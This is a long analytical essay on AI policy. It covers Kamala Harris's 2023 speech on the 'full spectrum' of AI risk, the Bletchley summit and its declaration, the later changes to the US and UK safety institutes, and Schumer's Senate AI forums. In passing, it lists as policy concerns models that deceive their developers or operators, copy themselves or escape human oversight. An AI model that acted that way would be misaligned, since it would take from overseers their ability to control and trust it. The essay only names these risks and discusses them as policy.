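Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, began with how AI might help medicine, farming and the climate. She then warned of cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and of biological weapons, designed with AI, that could endanger millions of lives. She said people often call these threats existential because they could endanger "the very existence of humanity". She called them profound and said they demanded global action.

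Other threats, she went on, were already causing harm and "to many people, also feel existential". She asked whether it was not existential for an older man when he loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, or for a young father's family when he goes to prison because of biased face-recognition software. She asked the same about democracy when a flood of AI-made falsehoods leaves people unable to tell fact from fiction. She concluded that anyone defining AI safety must consider "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions.

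Harris uses the word "existential" in more than one sense. In the debate about extinction, a threat is existential if it could end the human species. When Harris asks about the man who loses his health plan, she means that the loss could wreck his life. It could, but this does not make his case comparable to a pandemic. Her democracy example is closer to the original meaning, because an institution can cease to exist. Biological weapons fit the word less well than she suggested. If one killed ten million people, or about one in 800, humanity would survive.

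Without playing on the word "existential", Harris could still have argued that AI safety should cover any serious harm that AI does to people. Road safety officials try to prevent ordinary collisions as well as motorway pile-ups, and they do not need to prove that a collision is a catastrophe. By using "existential", she made the four examples sound as grave as the first two dangers and avoided comparing them.

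Such a comparison depends on numbers that Harris did not give in her questions. Suppose faulty software wrongly cuts 50,000 people off from health care every year, and one in a thousand of them dies as a result. That is 50 deaths a year. Suppose also that each year there is a one in 10,000 chance that somebody uses AI to release a virus that kills 100 million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, far more than from the software. If the chance is one in ten million, the expected toll is ten deaths a year, fewer than from the software. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance, and Harris's question about how a man feels when he loses his health plan does not help to estimate it.

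Her defenders can reply that she was not ranking the dangers. She said that "we must manage all these dangers", and the White House official who briefed reporters said she believed governments could and must address both kinds. A government also doesn't need a forecast to repair a program that is failing people today. The AI Now Institute's *The AI debate is happening in a cocoon* argues for attending to present harms because they fall disproportionately on society's most vulnerable people. These are good reasons to include present harms in the definition, but an agency with 50 testers would still need another way to decide how many of them should work on viruses and how many on health plans.

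The Spectator's *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI* (2023) objected that people already drop older patients from health plans by mistake, imprison the innocent and spread lies without help from a computer. But people also already launch cyberattacks and have made biological weapons, so the same objection would also dismiss the catastrophic risks. What matters is how much AI adds to these harms. A clerk who misreads a rule harms the people whose files he handles, whereas faulty software can repeat the mistake for everyone in a state on the same day. The magazine's better point was that AI was supposed to compensate for human error. If software wrongly drops two people in a hundred and clerks drop three, switching the software off would do more harm. Harris did not discuss that possibility.

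The Spectator also complained that "not everything is about civil rights" when a badly programmed technology might kill everyone. It predicted that AI would divide politics into two camps, with Elon Musk and others on the right who feared extinction in one and Harris and Nick Clegg in the other. But Clegg, a Meta executive, had called fears about AI a moral panic, while Harris had just called the catastrophic threats profound and asked for legislation.

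### What the shift achieved, and what she left out

Redefining "existential" let Harris challenge Sunak's priorities without disputing his facts. If she had said that catastrophe was unlikely, she would have contradicted scientists whom President Biden had met and undercut the reporting duty for powerful models that Biden had created two days earlier. Instead, she accepted the warning and also applied "existential" to harms that AI was already causing.

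It also meant people on both sides could approve of the speech. Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation*, written for readers who favour regulation, cites her words on the existence of humanity as evidence that she took existential risks seriously. The New York Times headlined its report "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris", and the White House promoted that report in its press summary, *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision for the Future*. David Evan Harris, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and is not related to her, admired how she had linked present and future harms, telling FedScoop in *Harris likely to combine Biden AI policies with Silicon Valley-informed approach* that few leaders had "walked that tightrope so effectively".

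Both of Harris's catastrophic examples involve people who use AI as a weapon. She did not mention that humans might lose control of AI itself, the danger that most worried Bengio and Russell, although it was on the British agenda and Sunak had spoken about it six days before. The omission simplified her argument, because a man who threatens a woman with deepfakes and a terrorist who designs a virus are both criminals with a new tool, and Harris, a former prosecutor, had experience dealing with criminals. Police work and tighter laboratory security are of little use against a model that deceives its own developers.

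Biden's order covers models that could evade human control, so the omission did not reflect a gap in American policy. At Bletchley the next day, a journalist called out to ask Harris whether AI would "exterminate us", and she did not answer (Green, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*). Her silence is weak evidence of her opinion, because politicians often ignore shouted questions.

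### Four announcements

Harris's most important announcement was a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) gives the institute work at both ends of her spectrum of risks, testing models for dangerous capabilities and writing technical guidance for regulators on issues such as watermarks, privacy and algorithmic discrimination.

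She also announced the draft rules for agencies' use of AI, and said that 30 countries had joined a non-binding American declaration on military AI. Its supporters promise to conduct legal reviews of military AI, test it rigorously and use it in line with international humanitarian law. The 30 included Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not China or Russia.

In her fourth announcement, Harris said that ten philanthropic foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar and Open Society, had committed more than $200 million to AI work in the public interest. Their five aims were to protect democracy and rights, promote innovation in the public interest, help workers, improve transparency, and support international rules. Tech Policy Press credits Ami Fields-Meyer, Harris's technology adviser, with securing the money.

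The pledge may have been the most practical help that critics of the extinction framing got from the speech. Groups worried about catastrophe already had a wealthy funder in Open Philanthropy. The ten foundations were natural funders for the critics, and Ford, MacArthur and Open Society had helped fund the founding of Timnit Gebru's institute. It is unclear how much of the money was new, because the White House did not give a period for the spending or separate new grants from ones the foundations would have made anyway.

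### The AI Safety Institute after Biden

The institute began testing models, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new ones before release. But Congress never wrote the institute's tasks into law, so the next administration could change them with an announcement. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, said he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

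According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick wanted the renamed centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for foreign influence in rival countries' AI. Lutnick kept the two dangers that Harris had named first, cyberattacks and biological weapons, but left out discrimination. According to a NIST presentation (2025), the centre would stay inside the agency and be industry's main contact in government for testing commercial models.

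In September 2026 President Trump ordered departments to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. By October the institute had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Trump's science adviser and his national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information.

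In November the Associated Press found that staff at the US center for AI safety had begun reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the same story, describes a "tiny" division with no permanent leader that has stopped publishing its research. Harris had promised "rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use", but without published results, people outside the government can't easily judge how rigorous the tests are.

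### Where the argument came from

Harris had been discussing both kinds of risk together for months. In May, after meeting the heads of AI companies, she spoke of security, civil rights, privacy and democracy in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (Harris, 2023), and recalled protecting older people from online scammers as California's attorney general. Her office there had also prosecuted a man who ran a website for intimate pictures posted without consent, a crime much like the one in her deepfake example. In July she met civil-rights, labour and consumer leaders and rejected the "false choice" between innovation and protection, which she raised again in London.

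Accounts differ on how much Harris led AI policy. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, said that the voluntary commitments the companies made in July were her idea. But Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, told FedScoop that her role in the administration's AI work had been "inconsistent", and thought she got the task because she already knew Silicon Valley. Zients had an obvious reason to praise a colleague, but his claim is plausible because she had obtained a similar agreement on privacy from app companies when she was attorney general.

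Two letters sent that week asked for much the same thing as the speech but are unlikely to have shaped it. The White House had already said on 26 October that Harris would use the trip to argue for civil, labour and consumer rights and for including civil society in AI policy. The unions and rights groups wrote to Sunak on 30 October. The next day, Markey and Jacobs asked Harris for a broader definition of AI safety, and asked her to raise algorithmic decisions on housing, credit, jobs, education and criminal justice at the summit. *Kamala Harris to urge AI summit to look beyond doomsday risks* (Stickings, 2023) reported the same day that the United States would urge the world to face the "full spectrum of risks".

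The idea more probably came from the people around the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The older man who loses his health plan resembles one of the Blueprint's own examples. Markey and Jacobs cite the July editorial on AI safety by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, the Blueprint's lead author, in support of their request. According to the White House official who briefed reporters, Harris often asked "existential to whom?" and wanted to know whose biases went into the code and who had been at the table. Before Fields-Meyer advised Harris, he was Nelson's chief of staff, as Boston Global Forum's *World Leader in AIWS Alondra Nelson and Ami Fields-Meyer* (2024) notes. He could have brought Nelson's question to Harris, though a politician with Harris's background could also have thought of it herself.

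### A speech during somebody else's summit

The White House was open about wanting to redirect the debate. According to its briefing note, which Bilbassy-Charters passed on to other reporters, many people thought governments should have "an overriding focus on the catastrophic threats", and Harris was using her time in Britain to make the case for tackling other harms too. Her aides told Politico that she also meant to present the American approach as a blueprint for every country, including Britain. The Tech Oversight Project's *Kamala Harris seizes agenda as Rishi Sunak's AI summit kicks off* (2024), which reprints Politico's article, calls the speech a "gentle rebuke" to Sunak. One official recalled that Harris had been pressing colleagues since June for a timetable for Biden's order, and others said she wanted it finished to have something to show on the trip.

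The timing annoyed some people in Britain. Harris had invited several research groups to a private event at the embassy that day, so some guests might have to leave Bletchley early, according to Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI risks* (2023). Sachin Dev Duggal, the founder of a London AI company, told Reuters that this "undermines the core focus here". Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, said the Americans had "definitely cut across the summit", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). Sunak had said the week before that Britain's AI safety institute would be the world's first. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, then announced an American one at the summit.

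However, a British official told Bloomberg that the Americans had revealed their plan for an institute months earlier, and that the two governments had agreed to announce it during the summit. Britain had thus agreed to at least part of what looked like upstaging. Harris did, however, choose to speak away from the conference to get more press attention, Bloomberg reported, and her team was pleased with the result. A source in Britain's technology department told Reuters that the American "policy blitz" was not necessarily bad, but "we would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early".

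Sunak showed no irritation in public. When Harris arrived at Downing Street that evening, he told her that the speech had been "incredibly significant" (*Remarks by the Vice President Prior to a Meeting with Prime Minister*, Harris, 2023). He told Politico that he was really pleased by the speech and the order, and denied that Washington had stolen his thunder. He had little reason to say anything else, since he had sought Biden's backing in June for the summit and most leading AI companies were American.

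Matt Clifford, who was running the summit for Sunak, responded to her argument by telling reporters that people made too much of the distinction between short-term and long-term risks, because companies were already training models in some cases 50 times more powerful than existing ones. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks catastrophe must be far away, but it does not address Harris's point about the older man and the young father, whose troubles came from software already in use.

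### Thanks from campaigners, and a day at Bletchley

On 10 November the Tech Oversight Project (2023), which campaigns for regulation of large technology companies, published a letter thanking Harris, signed by itself and 18 other groups, including Public Citizen, Access Now and America's two largest teachers' unions. The signatories praised her for "shifting public attention to these immediate harms" and added examples, such as deepfakes in Slovakia's election and a fake recording of the British opposition leader, Keir Starmer. They made no specific request of her beyond continued leadership, though they hoped Congress would act. The press release contrasted her concern for present harms with "industry-led talking points", a contrast she had not drawn herself. Encode Justice, the youth group that also campaigned on catastrophic risks, signed the letter.

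Harris repeated her message at Bletchley on 2 November in two closed sessions, the first with other leaders and the second also with company heads and civil-society groups. According to the White House's account in Green's pool report, she planned to call for action against biased algorithms used by lenders, doctors and landlords, and to insist that workers' voices not be sidelined in any conversation about the future of AI, although no trade union was taking part in the summit.

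Afterwards Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley*, said that part of the American role had been "to require" some appreciation of the full spectrum of risks. She wanted people to define existential threats by whom they might harm as well as by what they were. She also said the United States had made it a priority for civil society to have "an equal voice at the table", which is nearly the wording of the unions' letter to Sunak.

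A reporter asked whether the other leaders were coming round to her view. Harris replied that the American voice had been "significant" and talked mostly about the place of civil society, without naming a leader who had changed position. Answering a later question, she said that disinformation was one of the biggest concerns of most leaders she had spoken to. If so, many of them may have shared part of her view before she arrived. Nothing she told them that day could have altered the Bletchley Declaration, which their governments had agreed the day before.

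## The Bletchley summit and the wording of its declaration

Governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the day Harris spoke in London. It included concerns from both sides of the argument, listing human rights, fairness, bias and privacy in one paragraph and warning of "catastrophic" harm in the next. But most of what the governments agreed to do concerned frontier AI, which had been the summit's subject since Rishi Sunak's officials began planning it.

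### Which risks the summit would cover

On 4 September 2023 the UK government announced that the summit would focus on risks that the most powerful systems create or make much worse. The announcement gave one example, information that could undermine biosecurity. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had met civil-society groups the week before. Three days after the announcement, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) offered advice from the Ada Lovelace Institute in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*. Their list of AI's risks began with bias.

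The scope paper, which the UK government published on 25 September, defines AI safety very broadly, as preventing and reducing harm from AI, whether to individuals, groups or nations, and whether physical, psychological or economic. By that definition, a wrongful arrest caused by face-recognition software is a safety failure. The paper then narrows the summit to two categories of risk: misuse, such as using AI to plan a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control over advanced systems whose goals do not match ours.

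Officials wrote that they did not want to play down misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation, but thought other bodies were better placed to deal with them. They named the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies), the Council of Europe, the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI. Dividing the work this way is sensible if all of it gets done. For action within Britain, the scope paper relied on a March 2023 white paper in which the government asked existing regulators to apply some general principles and proposed no new law.

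The word "frontier" limited the agenda as well. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had set up an industry body in July and defined frontier models as those that exceed the best existing ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who called this a "moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation. The British definition covered models that "match or exceed" the best available, so ministers could discuss GPT-4, but it still left out most hiring software.

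Bias was on the agenda three weeks later, when the UK government released the summit programme on 16 October. The programme had four sessions on risk: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI into society. The last session covered disruption of elections, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. Its description did not mention mass automation, the excluded topic that mattered most to the unions. The session also dealt only with frontier AI, so a landlord's tenant-screening program was relevant only if it was built on a large general model.

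The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI*, published on 25 October, covers societal harms as well as misuse and loss of control, with passages on false information, jobs and bias. It describes catastrophic loss of control as "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and records the objection that the subject distracts from present harms. Outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, commented on the paper. Officials said it was not government policy.

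The discussion paper also tries to connect the two sets of worries by suggesting that discrimination is a kind of alignment problem, since a biased system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. That description fits an employer who wants the best candidates and gets software that marks down women, but not a company whose scheduling software cuts workers' hours as the managers hoped. Alignment research might help the employer, but the company's workers need a law or a union to protect them.

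Despite these additions, officials kept describing the summit much as before. In a release about the discussion paper and two other papers, the UK government repeated that the summit would focus on risks at the frontier, such as misuse by non-state actors.

### What the declaration says

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) has ten paragraphs, which contain the word "catastrophic" once but not "extinction" or "existential". The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, India and Brazil, agreed to it, and New Zealand joined a year later.

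| Paragraph | Risks | What the governments say or agree to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Affirm that AI should be safe and "human-centric" |
| 2 | None, though it notes that AI is already used in housing, employment and justice | Affirm the need to develop AI safely and use it for good |
| 3 | Human rights, fairness, bias, privacy, deceptive content | Welcome work in other forums and affirm that these issues are urgent |
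| 4 | Misuse, "issues of control", catastrophic harm | Affirm that understanding and addressing these risks is "especially urgent" |
| 5 | A "broad range", then frontier risks | Resolve to cooperate on all of them, and to "intensify" cooperation on frontier risks |
| 6 | Unequal access to AI | Welcome policies that help developing countries |
| 7 | Misuse and "issues of control" | Encourage developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangers |
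| 8 | Frontier risks | Set an agenda of shared evidence and national policies |
| 9 | Frontier risks | Resolve to support a network of scientific research |
| 10 | Frontier risks | Resolve to keep talking, continue research and meet again in 2024 |

The third paragraph contains nearly all the language of the present-harms agenda. Its list includes transparency, accountability, human oversight and data protection as well as the topics in the table, and the governments call all of these issues "critically important". They welcome other people's efforts and "the recognition" that these matters need attention, but do not promise to act themselves. The remaining seven paragraphs do not mention human rights, bias or privacy. The declaration never mentions discrimination, surveillance or workers.

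The declaration's fourth paragraph describes "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI. These may come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and the governments were especially worried about them in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They wrote that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the countries had agreed AI might be a catastrophic risk "to humanity", but that phrase is not in the declaration.

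"Issues of control" is also milder than "loss of control", the phrase in the scope paper. It covers even a chatbot that ignores an instruction, so a signatory that thought the idea of a machine takeover absurd could still accept the wording.

The declaration connects present harms and frontier risks in two ways. First, it describes both as urgent, but frontier risks as "especially" so. Second, it includes the claim that frontier systems may "amplify" problems such as disinformation, so a present harm can count as a frontier risk if a powerful model makes it worse. It makes no similar connection between bias and frontier systems.

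The declaration mentions housing and fairness, but no government took on a duty to help a tenant turned down by biased software. The promises about frontier AI were weak too. No country undertook to pass a law, spend money or stop a dangerous model, and companies received only encouragement. Still, officials can organise the promised research network and further summit, which need staff and budgets.

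The governments made one general promise, in the fifth paragraph, to work together on the broad range of risks "through existing international fora and other relevant initiatives". The scope paper had proposed this division of labour in September.

### Where "existential" does appear

The UK government's notes on the first day's discussions, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), use the word "existential" in two quite different ways. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the session on loss of control. Its summary states that current models "do not present an existential risk", and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that escaped human oversight. But it also states that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models. Participants raised the possibility of a pause in some aspects of frontier development. The pause letter had called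 for a pause seven months earlier, but the declaration included nothing like it.

Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the session on society. According to its summary, frontier AI already poses "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Harris used "existential" in a similar way that day, though the session may not have taken the word from her. Participants wanted governments to apply existing law on privacy and liability, test models in real-world conditions, and put ordinary citizens on advisory boards.

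Other sessions reached conclusions that campaigners on either side could have cited. The group on unpredictable advances, meeting a day after Mozilla's signatories had defended openness, noted that nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released. Participants in the scientists' session thought the burden of proving safety should stay with the companies that sell AI, and warned against a concentration of power like the one that came with the internet.

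On 2 November the UK government, as host, reported in its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) that participants found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing". A ministerial statement in the UK Parliament a week later repeated the phrase. Yet in the summary's section on current risks, participants ask for these to be tackled with the same energy and urgency as risks at the frontier. The two passages are hard to reconcile and probably reflect different participants' views, since the summary mentions "a range of views" about priorities.

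The hosts again referred current risks to other bodies, mainly the G7 and the Council of Europe, which was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. They recorded bolder ideas about frontier AI for later summits. One was that governments might presume a model dangerous until someone proved it safe. The American civil-rights groups had wanted a similar presumption for software that affects people's rights.

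### Why the wording is mixed

Some of the Bletchley declaration's wording appears to come from a text that the summit's critics had no part in. On 9 September 2023 the leaders of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, adopted a declaration in New Delhi. Its paragraph on AI lists eleven things that must be addressed, from the protection of human rights to data protection. The Bletchley declaration lists the same eleven in the same order, changing only "biases" to "bias mitigation". Its sentence about a "pro-innovation" approach that maximises benefits and takes account of risks also follows the G20 text closely.

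Fifteen of the 28 countries at Bletchley, including China, India, Brazil, the United States and Britain, belong to the G20 and had accepted these words less than eight weeks before. Diplomats who need a quick agreement often reuse language their governments have already cleared, which explains the third paragraph better than any campaign does. The vocabulary was already in use in 2019, when the OECD adopted principles on fairness, transparency and accountability and the G20 drew on them.

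The fourth paragraph has a different origin. The two risks it pairs, deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control, match the two categories in the British scope paper. The declaration seems to be largely a British text about frontier AI, preceded by a G20 text about everything else, which would explain why the two halves have so little connection.

The need for agreement among so many governments also affected the declaration's wording in other ways. The declaration refers twice to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which allows China, the EU and the United States to keep regulating AI in their own ways. It says a good deal about development and the digital divide, which concerned countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia but had not been the top priority of either the company heads or their Western critics. Matt Clifford told MPs that countries also disagreed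 about whether bias was a safety risk at all. The drafters avoided that dispute by calling bias important and using the phrase "particular safety risks" only for frontier AI.

American insistence may have helped, since Harris's officials could have defended the third paragraph against anyone who wanted it shorter. But they did not need to write it, and her phrase about the "full spectrum" of risks is not in the declaration.

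Civil-society pressure explains the programme better than it explains the declaration. On 25 September bias was outside the summit's focus, but by 16 October it was part of a session, after weeks of British groups asking for a wider agenda. The UK government was also consulting other countries, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 then, so the push to include bias could have come from any of them. The unions' letter about the invitations came two weeks after the programme.

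The G7 had also addressed both kinds of risk. On 30 October it published a code of conduct in which it asked developers of advanced AI to look out for help with weapons, models that copy themselves, and harmful bias and discrimination. All seven members were at Bletchley, so a declaration that mentioned only catastrophe would have departed from what these governments had just said elsewhere.

Britain also had its own reasons to word the declaration cautiously. Sunak wanted both China and the United States to attend the first summit, and his officials knew that many experts doubted the more extreme scenarios. Including present harms in the text satisfied some critics without creating work for anyone. On the day, the UK government (2023) presented the declaration as an agreement about the opportunities and risks of frontier AI.

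### What governments built afterwards

On 26 October, Sunak promised an AI Safety Institute, and the UK government published its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), during the summit. In the foreword, Donelan concedes that some of the risks are "contentious and polarising". She then quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley who later predicted that machines might design ever better machines: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

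The institute was to test advanced models in four areas:

1. skills that could help criminals or terrorists, such as hacking and chemistry;
2. effects on society, including biased output, loss of privacy, manipulation and systemic discrimination;
3. the strength of a model's safeguards;
4. abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

So the present-harms agenda had a firmer place in the new institute than in the declaration. The document suggests building tools to check training data for bias. But the institute was not a regulator. It would not certify models as safe or decide whether companies could release them, and firms would share information with it voluntarily.

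A smaller group agreed on testing models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, but not China, India or Brazil, which had all agreed to the declaration. The idea of a national testing body still spread, and by late 2026 ten other countries had similar organisations, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

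The summit's other lasting product was a scientific report. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support an independent review of frontier AI, and Britain asked Bengio to lead it, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The review's first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, was broader than the summit, covering bias, privacy, copyright and jobs as well as biological weapons and loss of control. The second edition, in February 2026, focuses on emerging risks at the frontier and no longer has a section on bias.

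The Council of Europe, rather than the summit, produced the one significant instrument on present harms, a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy that it opened for signature in September 2024. Britain, the United States and the EU signed it the day it opened. The treaty is meant to be legally binding, which the declaration is not. But it exempts national security. It also leaves each government considerable freedom over how to deal with private companies, so a worker dismissed by an algorithm would still depend on her own country's law.

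### Broader summits and a narrower institute

The later summits moved away from the extinction framing. At a smaller summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and governments added innovation and inclusivity to safety as aims. France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit, and the closing statement dealt with jobs, the environment, market concentration and poorer countries' access to AI. India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, had "people, planet and progress" as its themes and "safe and trusted AI" as one of seven working areas.

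Critics of Bletchley had asked for some of this. But the attention to jobs and inequality came with a strong emphasis on investment, and the hosts talked less about catastrophe without talking more about regulating companies. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. About sixty countries, including China, signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain declined. The British government complained that the text had too little on national security and on how global governance would work in practice.

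Three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Fortune (2025) described Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as striking "a very similar note" to a warning against being too risk-averse.

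Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. Neither remark fits the institute's founding document, which listed biased output and systemic discrimination among the first things it would probably test. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" in The Independent's article *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

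Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The challenge had opened in October 2023 with up to £400,000 for projects to reduce discrimination. By comparison, the taskforce that became the institute had started with £100 million.

After the change, the institute still dealt with present dangers as well as distant ones. It gained a new team, shared with the Home Office, to study crimes that people were already using AI to commit, such as fraud and making sexual images of children. It lost the part of the present-harms agenda in which the wrongdoer may be an employer, a landlord or the state. Kyle kept loss of control on the agenda, and cited the warning in Bengio's report that risks might come "from the models themselves".

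Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but point out that it still cannot compel a company to give it access. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading laboratories to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The testers regained access after 17 days. A law could require companies that sell in Britain to submit their models, but no British government has passed one.

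Britain's prime minister has since been more explicit about control than the Bletchley declaration, which referred only to "issues of control". On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems, a principle he wants every country to adopt, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he hopes the G20 will reach an agreement in 2027, and that he saw evidence of AI in a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before. The institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

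## Senator Schumer's AI Insight Forums

Some duties on landlords, employers and most AI companies were beyond Biden's powers, and only Congress could impose them. In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the US Senate, held nine AI Insight Forums to discuss what such laws should contain. More than 150 people spoke at them, including some who had written the warnings about extinction and some who had spent the year attacking those warnings. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap for legislation, which proposed a great deal of money for AI research and very few rules.

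### How the forums worked

Schumer announced the forums in June 2023, arguing that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI. Senators question a few witnesses in public at a hearing, whereas each forum was a closed-door discussion among 15 to 22 invited speakers. Schumer moderated with his fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Other senators could attend, but they could not ask questions at the first meeting. The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, later explained that AI did not fit within any single committee's remit and that they had wanted an "unvarnished discussion" between people who seldom met.

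Miller (2023) listed the speakers at each meeting in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, for the website Tech Policy Press, and interviewed many of them afterwards. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended the first forum, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law, and asked why Schumer had shut out even the press. Lazzaro (2023) had complained the day before, in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I*, that the government was limiting who took part in the conversation. Schumer argued that privacy made people frank, and some senators found the meetings useful. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, had expected "a nothingburger" but said she learned a lot. Schumer's office published the speakers' written statements but not the discussions, so outsiders have to rely on what participants chose to tell reporters.

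| Date (2023) | Subject | Speakers | Make-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | General introduction | 22 | About 60% from large technology companies |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 | Investors, company heads and academics, with the NAACP and the AFL-CIO |
| 1 November | Workforce | 15 | 5 from unions, 4 from industry, 3 academics, 3 from think tanks |
| 1 November | High-impact uses | 16 | 7 from industry, 3 academics, and others including consultants and rights groups |
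| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | Technology companies, civil-rights groups, think tanks, 2 state officials |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | Consumer and rights groups, companies, trade associations, 1 union |
| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | Film, music, news and technology industries, academics, 3 unions |
| 6 December | "Doomsday scenarios" | 17 | AI researchers, companies, policy groups |
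| 6 December | National security | 21 | Mostly technology and defence companies, with 2 civil-society groups and 1 union |

These numbers come from Miller. The senators' list has 31 names for the first meeting, apparently because it includes deputies and advisers who came with the main speakers.

The series got its reputation from the first forum, where the speakers included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates, and more than 65 of the 100 senators attended. The later meetings were more balanced. Of the 108 speakers at the first six forums, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including unions and think tanks) and 14 from universities. If about 13 of the 22 people at the first meeting represented large technology companies, industry supplied roughly 31 of the 86 speakers at the next five, or 36 per cent.

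Apart from the four hosts, only two senators, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, attended any part of the forum on catastrophic risk. The companies' chief executives had the largest audience, a point that critics who counted the companies' seats could also have made.

### Innovation, 24 October

Schumer told the Senate that innovation was "our north star for AI", according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*, and he devoted the second forum to it. The guests disagreed about almost everything else. The week before, Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto that appeared to equate regulating AI with murder. Max Tegmark's institute had written the pause letter, and Alondra Nelson had led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Derrick Johnson, president of the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, had backed the campaign to make the Blueprint binding.

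The meeting was apparently polite. At the first forum, Schumer had asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and every speaker had raised a hand. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the Blueprint, thought this shifted the debate from whether to regulate to what the rules should be. That was optimistic, because almost anyone can agree that government has some role. Andreessen's firm, for example, accepted rules against the misuse of AI but opposed nearly any rule on developing it.

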